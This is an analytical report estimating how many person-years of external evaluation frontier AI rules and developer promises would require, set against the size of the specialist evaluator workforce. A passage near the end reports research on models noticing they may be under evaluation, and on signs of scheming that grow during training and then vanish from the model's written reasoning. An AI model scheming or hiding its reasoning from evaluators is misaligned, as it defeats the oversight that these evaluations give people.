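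If only signatories follow the Code, its central figure falls to about 42 evaluations. State promises would then add a few, because non-signatories make four or five of the 15 models. Adding one promised evaluation for each of those models, plus the Commission's 5, would bring the total to about 52 (calculated).

The figure of 5 for the Commission is the midpoint of its range. It is probably too high until the Commission first uses its power. The audits have their own row because they are a separate kind of work.

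The table leaves out the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI because no law requires them. Their work could still supply evidence for the summaries of internal-use risk that California requires, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

### From evaluations to person-years

An evaluation would take 60 person-days if three people worked on it for the 20 business days that the Code suggests. The Code's 20, 60 and 240 evaluations would then take 1,200, 3,600 and 14,400 person-days, or about 5, 16 and 65 person-years (all calculated).

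The team of three is an assumption. METR's recent projects had teams of about that size but ran for longer. At Anthropic, it had the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, because they had to clear up questions and gaps in earlier versions of their report. The 80 person-days used in earlier estimates therefore fit the reported work better than 60.

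| Person-years needed (calculated) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code evaluations, 80 person-days each | 7 | 22 | 87 |
| Commission evaluations, 80 person-days each | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Illinois audits | 1 | 16 | 68 |
| Total | 8 | 40 | 159 |

The audit row assumes that each audit takes 40 person-days in the low case (a short document review), 450 in the central case and 1,000 in the high case. The depth of the audits affects the total more than the number of companies does. If all eight developers in the central case chose the short review, the audits would need 1.5 person-years, and the total would fall from 40 to 25 person-years (calculated).

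The central audit figure may also include some model testing. It is based on the price of the lowest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, at which auditors read documents and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Illinois doesn't require those tests, so an auditor that relied on evaluations already done under the Code could finish sooner.

### Headcount and available time

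The eight specialist organisations have an estimated 95 to 200 people who run evaluations. In the central case, the evaluations would take 12% to 25% of their time, so by headcount there appear to be enough evaluators. Adding all the Illinois audits would raise this to 20% to 42%. The high case would take 80% to 167%, so 95 people couldn't do it even if they did nothing else (all percentages are calculated).

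But evaluators spend most of their time on other work. METR completed about six external evaluations in a year with 25 technical staff. At 80 person-days each, those took 480 of the 5,500 person-days available, or about 9%. METR's three projects with a known or estimated staffing level (the four-company risk report, the Hugging Face investigation and the Anthropic study) took a calculated 10% to 16% of the available time. Both figures include the risk report.

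The Code's 60 evaluations alone would need 11% to 23% of the whole workforce's time (calculated), so the field would fall short if organisations spent only 9% of their time on such evaluations, as METR did. It could close that gap by moving people from other projects, but many of those are also safety work, such as building new tests, investigating incidents or assessing whole companies.

The percentages leave out government testers, whose staff numbers for this work are unknown.

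### Why testers can't keep up

Beth Barnes of METR says there is far more work than her organisation can cover, 金融界 reports. Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help understanding or testing AI. A count of the evaluations the rules require would exclude these requests, but they take up the same evaluators' time.

A shallow test also counts as a full evaluation. If four people spent only one week on each of the 60 evaluations, the total would be about 5 person-years instead of 22 (calculated). The field could therefore reach the central number even if many testers had too little time.

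Expertise is another limit. The Code's 60 evaluations include 15 for each of four risks, and a biologist can't fill a gap in cyber testing. No specialist in the field concentrates on harmful manipulation, so those 15 evaluations could go undone even if evaluators of other risks had time to spare. But an evaluator can cover more than one risk. METR is known for work on loss of control, but its evaluations also cover finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

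### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input to the Code's central case. The last column gives the share of the 95 to 200 evaluators' time that the work would take.

| Change | Person-years (calculated) | Share of time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 60 evaluations, four people for 20 days | 22 | 11–23% |
| Half of the model-and-risk pairs exempt | 11 | 5–11% |
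| Two people per team | 11 | 5–11% |
| Eight people per team | 44 | 22–46% |
| New tests for each risk once a year | 27 | 14–29% |
| New tests for each risk every four months | 38 | 19–40% |
| Eleven-week investigations by 2.5 people | 38 | 19–40% |
| Two evaluators per risk | 44 | 22–46% |
| 30 models a year instead of 15 | 44 | 22–46% |

If evaluators could spend a quarter of their time on these tests, well over twice METR's 9%, the central case would need 87 people, which even the smallest workforce estimate would cover. It would need about 153 people if investigations took eleven weeks, or about 175 if each risk required two evaluators (all three figures are calculated). Either change would cause a shortfall if the true headcount is near 95, but not if it is near 200.

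Assigning two evaluators to each risk and having each carry out an eleven-week investigation would together cause a shortfall at any headcount in the range. The work would take 76 person-years, or 38% to 80% of everyone's time (calculated).

The rows on new tests depend on how long a test stays useful. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and its latest update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If three people each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would spend 2,400 hours, or 300 eight-hour person-days, before anyone tested a model. Spread over 15 models, that adds 20 person-days to each evaluation for that risk. If models become too capable for the tests every four months, each set covers only five models and adds 60 person-days to each evaluation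 (all calculated).

The choice of four months reflects METR's original measure, on which the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about that often. Three doublings a year would make the tasks eight times as long and timing people on them eight times as expensive (calculated). The real increase should be smaller, since METR can estimate how long a task would take instead of paying people to complete it, and contractors can do some of the timing. Evaluators also already spend part of their other time building tests, so a quarter may be too strict a limit for these two rows.

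Cyber tests have the same problem. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine ones, and that the network equipment maker Cisco built a new benchmark because it had no better way to measure its own security models.

AI could save some of this labour, but so far it helps more with analysing results than with designing evaluations. METR used most of its free model access at Anthropic to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. At OpenAI, the attack was so large that investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, Charnock and colleagues report. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

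### A peak month

The Code's central case would keep about 22 people busy if the work were spread evenly over the year. But releases cluster. In February 2025, for example, three large models came out within two weeks. Testing three such models for four risks each would take 12 evaluations. If four people worked on each evaluation during the same 20 business days, 48 people would be needed at once, which is more than twice the yearly average and 24% to 51% of the estimated workforce. If two evaluators, each with a team of four, tested every risk, 96 people would be needed, one more than the lowest workforce estimate (all calculated).

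Each field would need 12 people. METR could supply 12 for loss of control, though it would have to take them off other projects. A biology or cyber organisation with only ten testers would be two short even if all of them stopped their other work, so the developers would need a second organisation with the same expertise.

Shorter access periods greatly increase the number of evaluators needed at the peak. Fitting 80 person-days into one week would take 16 people per evaluation, or 192 for the 12 evaluations, which is close to the largest estimate for the whole field (calculated). Adding people wouldn't help where testers share a usage limit. In practice, a developer offering one week would get a less thorough test.

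Evaluators can use quiet months to build tests and train staff, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Audits are easier to schedule because the Illinois duty is annual and doesn't depend on release dates.

Evaluators could spread out their work by testing intermediate versions of a model during training, which would leave less to do just before release. Charnock and colleagues note that this need not delay a launch. But it would probably increase the total work for the year, because testing several versions takes more work than testing only the last one.

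### The case that there are enough evaluators

On the narrowest reasonable reading of the rules, demand is small. Suppose that only signatories use outside evaluators, that signatories make 70% of the 15 models near the frontier, and that half of the model-and-risk pairs are exempt as similarly safe. That leaves 21 evaluations. If three people spent 20 days on each, the evaluations would take about 6 person-years, or 3% to 6% of the workforce's time (calculated), which is less than METR's present share.

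Growth rates also support this reading. The number of new models near the frontier is forecast to stay at about 15 a year, while METR's staff grew about 26% a year, a rate that doubles a workforce in three years (calculated). Brundage and colleagues see a large pool of potential auditors in universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and could work part-time after some extra training.

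The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability thresholds. It says assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, rather than re-running everything.

That argument goes further than the Code, which still requires an outside evaluator for a model far from any danger threshold if the model is clearly better than its predecessors. The Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that people with both testing skill and deep knowledge of a risk remain scarce. Developers can benefit from reporting a shortage, because the Code excuses them when they can't find an evaluator, but testers report the same shortage.

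### The case that testing will outrun hiring

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the opposing view, based on the risks rather than the legal text. Axios quotes him arguing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so evaluating only the finished product would be too late to prevent it.

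Testing only the final version of a model could also miss behaviour that emerged during training, and the cause of that behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. They also describe how signs of scheming can increase during training and then become undetectable, for instance because the model stops writing down its reasoning.

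Evaluating internal models could add a lot of work. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Testing each model for four risks would have required 12 evaluations, or more than 4 person-years of work, for one company in about four months (calculated). If any of the models are closely related, evaluators could reuse part of the work.

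An outside reviewer can also reach a different conclusion from the developer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded teams to work continuously and publish at least every quarter. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 person-years of work annually, more than all 60 evaluations in the central case would take. Placing two at each, the minimum the US nuclear regulator stations at a power plant, would take 10 (both figures are calculated). Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release tests to embedded teams. Developers also cannot relabel existing projects as embedded evaluation. Anthropic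 co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, describes METR's acceleration study as separate from the embedded evaluators the company has promised.

Doubling the number of evaluators in three years would not increase the number of evaluations completed if each took twice as much work by then. Kinniment and colleagues find that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure as the models improve.

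Continuous teams would make up for some of the effort they require, because they wouldn't have to negotiate access and learn a company's systems again for every project, and they could start on an incident at once. Charnock and colleagues also expect demand for embedded work to help the field expand. Neither benefit removes the need for skilled people in the first few years, when organisations are still training them.

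### Where the two cases differ

| Input | Enough evaluators | Testing outruns hiring |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluations a year | 21 | 60 |
| Person-days for each | 60 | 140, including new tests every four months |
| People embedded at five developers | 0 | 30 |
| Person-years in total (calculated) | 6 | 68 |
| Share of evaluators' time (calculated) | 3–6% | 34–72% |

Both columns use the same workforce and the same 15 new models a year. Raising the number of evaluations from 21 to 60 adds about 11 person-years, the harder tests add 22, and the embedded teams add 30 (all calculated).

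The AI Office can settle much of the first difference by deciding on exemptions and on what non-signatories must do. The second depends on how quickly models outgrow their tests, which no regulator controls. Nearly half of the total difference comes from embedded teams, which developers have promised but no law requires. Both cases can therefore be right, the first about the work the rules create and the second about the work safety needs. If lawmakers required outside testing of internal models, much of the disputed work would become legally required.
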